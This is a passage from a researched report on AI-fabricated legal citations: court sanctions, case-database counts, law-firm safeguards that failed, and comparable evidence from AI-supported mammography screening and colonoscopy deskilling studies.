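Courts punish lawyers in large part for how they behave after someone notices the error. In June 2026, a federal appeals court on the West Coast fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court attributed the severity to their repeated lack of candour, according to Vaquill. By contrast, an Oregon law firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations satisfied the court with voluntary remedies, according to *Parade of Horribles*, an NWSidebar article from Washington's state bar.

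Leniency towards honest lawyers encourages them to own up to errors, as Reason wanted hospital staff to do, but it also weakens the incentive to check. A lawyer who files a brief unread, planning to apologise immediately if caught, can expect a mild penalty, less severe than the headline figures suggest.

### Who else must check

Rule 11 ties the duty to check a filing to the signature on it, but judges increasingly expect other people to check too. In February 2026, a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several lawyers in a patent suit against Overstock for signing filings that contained fabricated legal authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026). A Wyoming court had earlier fined the author of a brief $3,000 and two lawyers who signed it $1,000 each.

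A lawyer from another state often needs local counsel to appear alongside them, and local counsel may do little else. In the Oregon case, local counsel did not sign the briefs and told reporters that he had not written, reviewed or researched them. Clarke made him pay 15% of the defendants' fees, or $14,205.66, because a local rule required him to take a meaningful part in the case. But Clarke added that taking a meaningful part does not ordinarily include confirming the lead lawyer's citations.

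A federal judge in Delaware was more forgiving in November 2026. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Neither decision makes local counsel a reliable second reviewer. To change that, a court could require lead lawyers to send local counsel a draft several days before the deadline.

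The opposing lawyer is a more promising checker, as Avianca's lawyers showed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for two briefs with fabricated quotations and citations. But it refused to make that lawyer pay the other side's fees, because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fakes and apparently had not noticed them. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* suggests that this may be the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) argues that checking an opponent's brief is now a form of financial self-defence.

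Other judges have put similar pressure on opposing lawyers without fining them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a Chicago appeal in which about half the cases cited in an immigration brief did not exist or came from a different court. The judges fined the brief's author $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In a New York appeal over a fall on a sidewalk, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresented ones, and reproached both defendants' lawyers for saying nothing. One of those lawyers explained that she had read the brief but focused only on the part that concerned her client, the city.

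According to the library, American lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but no rule requires them to investigate every filing. An opponent still has a motive to look, and is a more independent check than a colleague at the same firm, because an opponent relies on different sources, gains from finding a fake case and may recover fees, as the Oregon defendants did. This check fails when both sides are careless, because a lawyer who has not checked their own brief is unlikely to catch a fake in someone else's. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, both sides cited cases that did not exist.

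Judges can also fail to check citations. Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego, told a conference that a California appeals court had reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. Campos described the decision, *Campos v. Munoz*, as a warning to judges that they can face discipline for approving AI-generated work unchecked (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

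A brief may now pass through its author, a co-signer, local counsel, an opponent and a judge, all of whom have some reason to check it. All five may still leave a citation unread, each suspecting that another has checked it, because of the social loafing that Cymek and colleagues measured. None of these court decisions makes particular people responsible for checking particular citations.

### What the case databases count

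The main source on how often this happens is a public database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations. It misses, for example, any fake that a judge notices but does not mention in writing.

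Willison (2025) noted in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database held 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025, 20 of them from that month. It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day between those last two dates, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

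Most of the people in these cases are not lawyers. In October 2026, 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in the same month. Lee provisionally classified 64% as concerning people without lawyers, 18% as concerning lawyers or their firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed AI errors as well as proven ones.

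For US lawyers alone, Vaquill counts 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. The number rose nearly fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If the current pace continues, 2026 will end with about 465 cases, a little more than twice as many as 2025. The percentage growth rate has therefore fallen sharply, though the 2026 count may still be missing decisions from recent months.

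### Who gets caught, and the reasons they give

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 US cases from Charlotin's database. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and two had more than a thousand lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw tools, so errors also occurred with specialised legal software.

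These shares do not show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn did not compare them with small firms' share of court filings, and says that solo and small practices dominate the American legal profession. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or settle matters with an opponent before a judge writes anything.

The lawyers' explanations include heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and misplaced trust in junior staff or co-counsel. In many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Lawyers facing sanctions have an incentive to give sympathetic explanations, and some lie. A Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern and was suspended. But overwork and poor database access are what Reason called latent conditions, and a fine does not change them. A lawyer working alone also has no colleague to review the work, so software is the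 most realistic structural control for half of these firms.

### Whether sanctions deter

The growing counts have made judges pessimistic. Elrod cited Charlotin's database and called false citations "a problem that is getting worse—not better", despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. Bush's remark about inadequate fines rests on the continuing stream of cases. Willison expected in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, and two years later called that expectation naive.

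The counts cannot support this conclusion on their own. A case enters the database only if someone files a brief with AI's help, an error survives until filing, and a court notices it and writes about it. If *N* is the number of briefs written with AI, *u* the share that lawyers file with an error still in them, and *d* the chance that a court exposes the error in writing, then

recorded cases = *N* × *u* × *d*.

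Sanctions on careless lawyers are meant to lower *u* by getting them to check their work. If the number of AI-assisted briefs (*N*) grew tenfold between 2024 and 2025 and the chance of exposure (*d*) doubled, recorded cases would have risen twentyfold with no change in *u*. They actually rose 14.8-fold, so *u* would have fallen by about a quarter, and sanctions might have been working. But if *N* only tripled and *d* rose by half, *u* more than tripled. Nobody has measured *N* or *d* well enough to tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

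Both *u* and *d* have probably risen. Lawyers are under pressure to use AI, which raises *u*. Decisions such as *Noland* push opponents to search for fakes, which raises *d* and adds recorded cases even if authors become more careful. Charlotin has also built an automated reference checker. But better models invent fewer cases, which lowers *u* even without court sanctions, and fabricated quotations attributed to real cases are harder to notice, which lowers *d*.

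Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids part of this problem. Self-represented people can lose their case or have to pay costs, but they have no licence to lose, and courts may treat them more gently. New York's state judges, for instance, have not imposed big fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If the threat of professional sanctions strongly deterred lawyers, the number of cases involving their AI errors should have grown much more slowly than the number involving self-represented people.

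When Pfefferkorn downloaded the database in October 2025, it had 114 US cases involving lawyers (after a few corrections) and 160 involving people without a lawyer. A year later, Vaquill counted 587 and 885, which are 5.1 and 5.5 times as many. The difference in growth is too small to suggest that sanctions had a strong effect on lawyers over that year. A strong effect is still possible, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public did, and the two counts classify people slightly differently.

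Repeat offenders are another reason to doubt that sanctions deter. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had received a warning only months before, and both lawyers in *Whiting* had a disciplinary record for lack of candour. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, including one with four cases in 30 days. But briefs take weeks or months to reach a judge, so some of these lawyers may have filed the second brief before anyone punished them for the first. The databases also record repeat offences but not the cases where a lawyer paid a fine and then checked every citation.

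Courts may also not yet have made sanctions likely enough to deter lawyers. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 are flagged for a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money. Some of the others are only warnings or orders to explain. A lawyer who reads about these cases could reasonably conclude that most people who are caught lose little, and some people are never caught. If so, the counts are better evidence of how weak, uncertain penalties affect lawyers than of how a dependable penalty would.

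The two kinds of lawyers in these records would also respond to different things. Lawyers who know that AI invents cases and file anyway are taking a risk, and a larger or more certain penalty increases it. Those who don't know need information, which they can get from news of sanctions but also from a warning that penalizes nobody. Elrod wrote that ignorance is no longer an excuse, and if lawyers are better informed now, the size and certainty of the penalty should matter more than they did in 2023.

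### Data that would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the error rate across all briefs, including those that nobody has challenged. Researchers could take a random sample of filings each year, run every citation through an automated checker and have lawyers confirm the errors it flags. Suppose they found invented cases in 100 of 10,000 briefs, and judges had noticed five of those 100. The chance of being caught would be about 5%, and repeating the audit would show whether the error rate was falling. The audit would also need to cover misquotations and misrepresented authorities, because a decline in invented cases might only mean that the models had changed.

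Researchers would also need to know which briefs were written with AI's help. Lawyers are unlikely to volunteer this to a judge, but an anonymous survey could estimate the share of such briefs in each court. Without that estimate, a fall in errors could mean either that lawyers were checking more or that they were avoiding AI for fear of sanctions.

Even a good audit would not isolate the effect of sanctions, because judges tend to impose them where the problem is already serious. It would help to compare courts before and after their first well-publicised sanction with courts that had not yet imposed one, but an experiment would be better. A court could send a randomly chosen third of its lawyers an account of recent penalties, send another third a description of the errors that AI makes and how to find them, and send the rest nothing. Auditing briefs from all three groups would show whether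 either message reduced errors and which reduced them more.

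## Law firms whose controls failed

Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample of US cases were solo practices, where no colleague could have reviewed the brief. Large firms can afford reviewers, training and commercial databases, so their failures are better evidence of which controls work. Butler Snow, Gordon Rees and Sullivan & Cromwell all had written AI policies in force when their lawyers filed false citations, and in each case someone outside the firm found the errors.

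### Five false citations at Butler Snow

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system, and the law firm Butler Snow defended Dunn. In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions, one to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco reconstructed how five false citations got into the motions.

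Four lawyers' names appeared under each motion, but only three people had handled the text. William Cranford wrote the drafts and sent them to his two supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, wanted cases to support two points of law, so he asked ChatGPT for some and added them without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed both motions and filed them with his own court login. The other supervisor, practice group leader William Lunsford, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about fifteen minutes.

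Cranford told the court that he did not usually check citations a supervisor had added. Lunsford said that in their group, whoever adds a citation makes sure it is accurate. He also said he would have read the draft more closely if he had been the only reviewer, but Reeves had already gone through it. He was describing the social loafing that Cymek and colleagues measured. As with the two-person crews in Skitka's flight experiment, adding people did not add independent checks.

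Their trust had some basis. Butler Snow later hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the filings these lawyers had made since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases, and no real cases that were irrelevant to the point they were cited for. Two bad filings in about 330 is 0.6%. At that rate, a $200 check would save the lawyer in the earlier example, who faces a $5,000 penalty, about $14. The comparison is rough, because many of the 330 filings probably involved no AI, but it helps to explain why two experienced lawyers did not check the citations.

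A simple database lookup would have exposed errors in at least four of the five citations. One led to a maritime injury case, and the only decision matching the name of another was a 1939 appeal over a traffic offence. Johnson's lawyers reported all five to the court eight days after the first motion.

In June 2023 Butler Snow's general counsel warned all the firm's lawyers by email that AI output could look well researched and still be "wholly inaccurate". The email required everyone except practice group leaders to get a leader's written permission before using such tools for research. It also required a full check of the results by traditional methods. Reeves, an assistant leader, needed permission, and he admitted that he knew the policy and broke it. Lunsford had never received a request, but a leader who gets none cannot tell whether lawyers are avoiding ChatGPT or using it without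 asking.

### Why the judge punished the lawyers and released the firm

Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She released two colleagues who had done no work on the motions, although their names had appeared under them.

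The judge found Reeves extremely reckless because he had ignored repeated warnings. Cranford had signed the motions without opening any of the added cases, though even a spot check would have revealed the problem. Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. Hours after the judge demanded an explanation, he asked to be excused from the hearing.

Manasco considered fines but rejected them. She listed earlier AI cases with penalties mostly between $500 and $5,000, and reasoned that courts would not be seeing so many of these cases if fines deterred lawyers. The number of cases cannot prove that, because AI use has also grown. Her stronger argument was that a fine has little effect on a lawyer whose client knows about the misconduct and keeps them on. The Alabama attorney general's office had told her that Lunsford was still its counsel of choice. Disqualification removes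 a lawyer from the case even if the client wants to keep them.

The firm was released in good part because of a gap in the rules. Rule 11 ordinarily makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but it does not apply to discovery motions, which deal with the exchange of evidence before trial, and both of Butler Snow's motions were discovery motions. Manasco could therefore sanction the firm only under the court's inherent power, which requires a finding of bad faith or something equivalent. She found that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", citing its early warnings and its costly investigation. In the Kansas patent suit against Overstock, where Rule 11 did apply, the federal district court found that all five lawyers who signed had violated it, although it released one from further sanctions.

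### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings in the company's New York bankruptcy case. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner had pointed out the errors.

In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described stricter safeguards than Butler Snow's. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked who had finished. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Dietderich conceded that the firm's lawyers had not followed the AI policies. The firm also had a general citation review, which missed the AI's errors and others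 that people had probably made. Carrier Management (2026) calls this a secondary review, but Dietderich did not say who did it or whether they opened the cited cases.

An annex to the letter corrects the errors paragraph by paragraph. It has 42 entries, 21 for the emergency motion and 21 for five other documents in the case, and some entries correct several errors. Among the entries for the motion, at least ten change a page number and at least five change quoted wording, sometimes only slightly. One replaces a sentence quoted from *In re Soundview Elite* with a paraphrase. Another replaces a quotation that accused defendants of having "obscured the disposition of estate assets" with milder words from the same case.

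Dietderich did not indicate which of the motion's errors came from AI. The firm did not think AI had caused any of the errors in the other documents, which included garbled report titles and a rule mistaken for a section of the Bankruptcy Code. If that is right, the citation review also missed many ordinary mistakes.

The firm filed a corrected motion, and Dietderich took responsibility for the failure to ensure accuracy. No sanction or ruling over the errors is publicly known.

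### Gordon Rees before and after its new policy

Cassie Preston, then senior counsel at Gordon Rees, represented a supplier that sought payment from a bankrupt Alabama hospital. *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025), by Judge Christopher Hawkins of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, describes what went wrong. Since June 2023, the firm had required its IT department to approve AI programs and users to verify any AI-generated material before it left the firm.

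On 29 July 2025, Preston filed a motion with invented cases, invented quotations and real cases that did not support her points. The next day the firm, unaware of the motion's faults, issued an updated policy that put more emphasis on verification. In August the hospital and one of its lenders listed the errors for the court. Preston responded on 26 August with two more filings that also contained false citations, and she reused an invented quotation, attributing it to a different case. The same day, she told Hawkins that nobody had used AI on the July motion, which she later admitted was untrue.

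Hawkins had questioned the authorities Preston cited at two hearings in July. The firm's management learned of the problem only after he ordered the firm to explain itself on 28 August, according to its response (Gordon Rees, 2025). Preston was handling the case without help from the firm's bankruptcy group. A second lawyer on the case, or a rule sending judges' complaints about citations straight to management, would have given the firm several weeks to step in before the August filings.

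The firm then paid the other parties' legal fees of $55,721.20 and searched about 2,700 of Preston's documents for court filings with citations. It found one more affected case, in Georgia. It assigned a partner to every case Preston had been handling alone. In September it adopted a policy that requires lawyers to check every citation in a pleading or confirm that a colleague has done so.

Hawkins reprimanded Preston, who had left the firm by the time of the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). He did not sanction the firm. The one gap he saw in its measures was the lack of any record that Preston had acknowledged its AI policies, so he ordered the firm to send the current policies and his opinion to every lawyer and collect acknowledgements. Signing one would probably not have stopped Preston, since she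 told Hawkins that she normally checked citations in Westlaw but had not done so this time, and she had already admitted that she lacked the time the case needed.

Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* reported in February 2026 that an opponent in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* had accused Gordon Rees of filing another brief with AI errors. No court is known to have upheld that accusation, but Hawkins's opinion does establish that the July policy failed to prevent the August filings.

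### What each safeguard could have stopped

Some controls work only if someone chooses to follow them, while others stop an unchecked brief from reaching the court even when the lawyer ignores the rules. The table sorts the three firms' safeguards by this difference.

| Firm | Safeguard | Could it stop an unchecked brief by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow, before | Warnings about AI | No |
| | Written permission to use AI for research | No, because ChatGPT works without it |
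| | Rule to verify AI output | No |
| | Supervisors' review of drafts | Only if a supervisor opened the cases |
| Butler Snow, after | Review of every citation before filing | Only if someone can hold the brief back |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, before | Training required for access to AI tools | No, because it controls access to the tools and not filing |
| | Rule to verify AI output | No |
| | General citation review | Only if the reviewer opened the cases |
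| Gordon Rees, before | Approval of AI programs by the IT department | No |
| | Rule to verify AI output | No |
| Gordon Rees, after | Cite-checking policy, training and signed acknowledgements | No |
| | A partner on each of Preston's cases | Only if the partner checked each brief before filing |

Sullivan & Cromwell's training requirement is the clearest example of an automatic block, since lawyers could not use the firm's AI tools until they had completed the modules. But the block came too early in the process to stop trained lawyers from filing whatever the tools produced.

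Butler Snow's new review could turn out to be either an individual duty or a structural control. The plan, as Manasco quotes it, requires somebody to confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. If the firm only tells its lawyers to do this, it has restated the duty Cranford already had. The review would be a structural release gate if filing staff refused any brief that arrived without a lookup report and a second lawyer's notes.

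### Whether the failures count against structural controls

None of the three firms is known to have had a mandatory lookup or a release gate when the false citations went out. Most of the controls that failed were policies restating a duty the lawyers already had. Reeves, for example, already owed the court accurate citations but was not checking them, and the firm's email telling him to check gave him a second reason to do so.

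Second reviewers are a structural control, and they also failed at Butler Snow and apparently at Sullivan & Cromwell. One could reply that Lunsford was never really a second reviewer of the citations, because nobody had told him to check them. But if every control that fails is reclassified as a mere policy, no failure could ever count against structural controls. It is fairer to conclude that these cases count against reviews in which the reviewer decides what to check and leaves no record of it.

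A sceptic can go further and argue that lawyers will get round any control. Cranford filed with his own login, and a gate in a firm's document system can't stop a lawyer from filing directly on the court's website unless the firm hands filing over to its staff. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency, which is when partners are most likely to demand an exception. A gate that opens when someone ticks "citations checked" still relies on that person's certification.

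A gate can also fail because it checks for the wrong kind of error. Looking up whether each cited case exists would have stopped Butler Snow's first motion, which contained four of the five false citations. It might have missed the one in the second motion, because a case of that name does exist. It would also have missed most of the page and wording errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. Catching those requires the kind of text search that Verma's results pointed to, which a large firm should be able to run with its database subscriptions. Even a check that misses some errors can help more than its recall implies, because one flagged citation is a good reason to open all the others.

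Ignoring a policy is much easier than getting round a gate, though the sceptic is right that gates can fail. Reeves broke the permission rule just by typing a question into ChatGPT, and nobody at the firm could see it. To get past a gate, he would have had to ask for an exception or enter a false record, and he seems to have been careless rather than dishonest. Preston is a harder case because a lawyer who gives a judge a false answer might also falsify a checklist. A firm would therefore want the software, not the lawyer, to produce the lookup report.

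Three cases cannot show how often these controls fail, because courts see only the briefs that get past them. If a gate at another firm stopped an invented case, no judge would have written an opinion about it. Neither Manasco nor Hawkins could compare the firm before them with one that had a gate.

### What sparing a firm rewards

The discovery exception applied when Manasco released Butler Snow, but Hawkins reached the same result for Gordon Rees without it. The bankruptcy version of Rule 11 applied to Preston's filings, and the firm accepted that it was responsible for her conduct. Hawkins still found a sanction on the firm inappropriate because it had taken reasonable steps before and after the problem came to light.

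Other firms can see which steps helped Butler Snow. In its response to Hawkins, Gordon Rees spent more than two pages on the Alabama decision and listed those steps, including the 2023 policy, the training and the search of past filings. It also described similar steps of its own. Four weeks later, Hawkins spared the firm as well.

As the economics of firm liability predicts, a firm that expects to escape the penalty has less reason to pay for prevention. Suppose a firm files 1,000 briefs a year and a gate costs $50 per brief, or $50,000 a year. Gordon Rees paid $55,721 in fees for one lawyer's filings. If those fees were the only loss, the gate would have to prevent about nine such incidents every ten years to pay for itself. An email about AI costs almost nothing, and judges have counted such emails in firms' favor. A gate might count for a little more, but that doesn't help a firm that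 already expects to escape the penalty.

Butler Snow also paid for Morgan Lewis's review, and it probably lost the work on Dunn's defence, since Manasco paused the case for thirty days so that Dunn's new lawyers could prepare. All three firms got publicity that would worry clients. For a firm with a valuable name, this may be reason enough to build a gate, whatever the courts do.

Leniency also gives firms a reason to search their own files thoroughly. Manasco decided not to suspend the three lawyers partly because the review had found nothing else. If courts punished firms just as harshly after an honest search, fewer firms would search.

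Courts could keep that reward and still ask more of firms. Manasco and Hawkins asked whether the firm had a sensible policy and whether it responded well. Courts could also ask what would have stopped the brief if the lawyer had ignored the policy and, where the rules allow it, make the firm share the sanction if it has no answer. Some firms would then buy a gate just for show, so the judge would need to see the gate's records, including the briefs it had held back. If the accusation in *Huynh* proves true, that court will have to decide whether a cite-checking policy is still a reasonable step when the firm's lawyers have filed unchecked citations since the firm adopted it.

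## Evidence from medicine and aviation in service

Unlike the Alabama judges, hospitals can compare work done with and without a control. They can randomly assign patients to different ways of working and find out later who was ill. Airlines and nuclear plants offer a different kind of evidence, because they have used automation for decades and their regulators require staff to keep practising.

### A redesigned reading system for mammograms

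In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. European guidelines recommend this because a second reader finds some cancers the first misses, but many countries are short of radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared double reading with a system in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one system or the other.

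In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they first looked unaided and then saw marks on the areas the software rated as suspicious. They had instructions to call back the women in the riskiest 1% for more tests, unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and a radiologist made the final decision on every scan.

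The new system detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. The missed cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. False alarms were equally common in the two groups.

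The saving in work was much clearer. In the interim results, which covered the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a cut of 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported almost the same cut in the full trial, where screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings instead of 2.4, so errors caught per unit of cost more than doubled, excluding the price of the software.

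Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within the follow-up period. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but a few of the cancers might never have caused any harm. Hernström and colleagues found more of the earliest, non-invasive cancers in the AI group but, somewhat reassuringly, no increase in the least aggressive grade.

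### Where the radiologists' time went

The interim results also show how the cancers found by screening were spread across the risk scores.

| Risk score | Readers per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. As in the earlier example, where the lawyer had reason to go on checking, the errors fell in a recognisable part of the work. The table probably overstates the score's accuracy a little, because two radiologists read the scans that the software rated as riskiest, and the table omits any cancer that a single reader missed in a low-scoring scan. But many such misses would have led to more interval cancers in the AI group than in the other group.

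Showing radiologists the risk score can cause automation bias, which Lång and colleagues intended to use. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans scored as high-risk. They took the unchanged false alarm rate as a sign that the bias had done no harm, but warned that radiologists might rely on the software too much once studies had shown it to be safe.

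The same kind of help can make readers miss more cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists reading 758 scans, half of them with cancer, found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. They also raised far fewer false alarms with AI. The researchers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its advice was probably too reassuring for these scans. A citation checker tuned on one model's drafts could mislead lawyers in a similar way when their firm switches to a model with a different error rate.

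Another design hides the AI's score from the radiologists while they read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan this way, and a high AI score sent it to a joint discussion even if both had passed it. The software is a more independent check because it cannot influence the radiologists before they decide, but both must still read every scan.

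The Swedish trial did not directly test the value of an individual duty. Trained radiologists were responsible for the decisions in both groups, and the trial did not vary what they had to answer for. No group had the software decide alone. In one respect, the new system relied more on the individual than the old one did. A single radiologist read the scans of 92% of the women in the AI group, and the software could not have called any of them back without that reading. The trial supports a division of labour in which a structural control shows responsible people where a second look is worth the time. It took place at one reading centre with 16 radiologists and tested the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall as a package, so its results don't show which part mattered most.

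### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Gommers and colleagues measured radiologists' performance with AI running. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' performance with AI switched off in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and the software marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

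In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. The centres then switched the AI on for some days and off for others. In the three months after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

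One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the software. But the study was observational. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told the Science Media Centre that this increase in workload could have lowered detection by itself. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could not fully check this because the reason for referral was missing for 37% of the examinations.

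The results on AI days add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. Tiredness or a change in patients would lower detection on both kinds of day, but so would a real loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The figures can't separate these explanations. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped, because they would have gone through the same winter and suspension.

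Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with so much experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They may simply have searched less hard because they had got used to a machine pointing out polyps. In the lawyer's model, that would be a change in effort and not in *v*, the ability to find errors. Lost effort needs a different remedy from lost skill and might recover much faster.

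### Later studies of the same question

Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory result. The table shows their figures beside the Polish ones, which are for adenomas.

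| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The estimate for the experienced doctors is precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but not to rule out a drop of two or three percentage points. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because, on average, almost a year and a half passed between their first phase and their last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

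The two studies also examined different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, lawyers at a firm whose citation checker breaks down might do badly in the first weeks and then recover. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not a dispute between rival groups of researchers.

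*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a setting closer to the Polish one, a Japanese hospital with AI in only half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, while those who had started with low rates stayed much the same. Three years is again long enough that doctors' learning could have masked a loss of skill.

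Budzyń and Romańczyk called their own study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. That seems right, since the Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance but only weak evidence that it will drop by a fifth.

These findings don't mean that hospitals should do without the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. The comparison hospitals make the design stronger than that of the Polish study, but the improvement was measured in doctors who had the AI available. A hospital could benefit for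 years without learning how well its doctors perform when the system is down, which is the danger that Gan and Gan's model describes.

### Practice that regulators require

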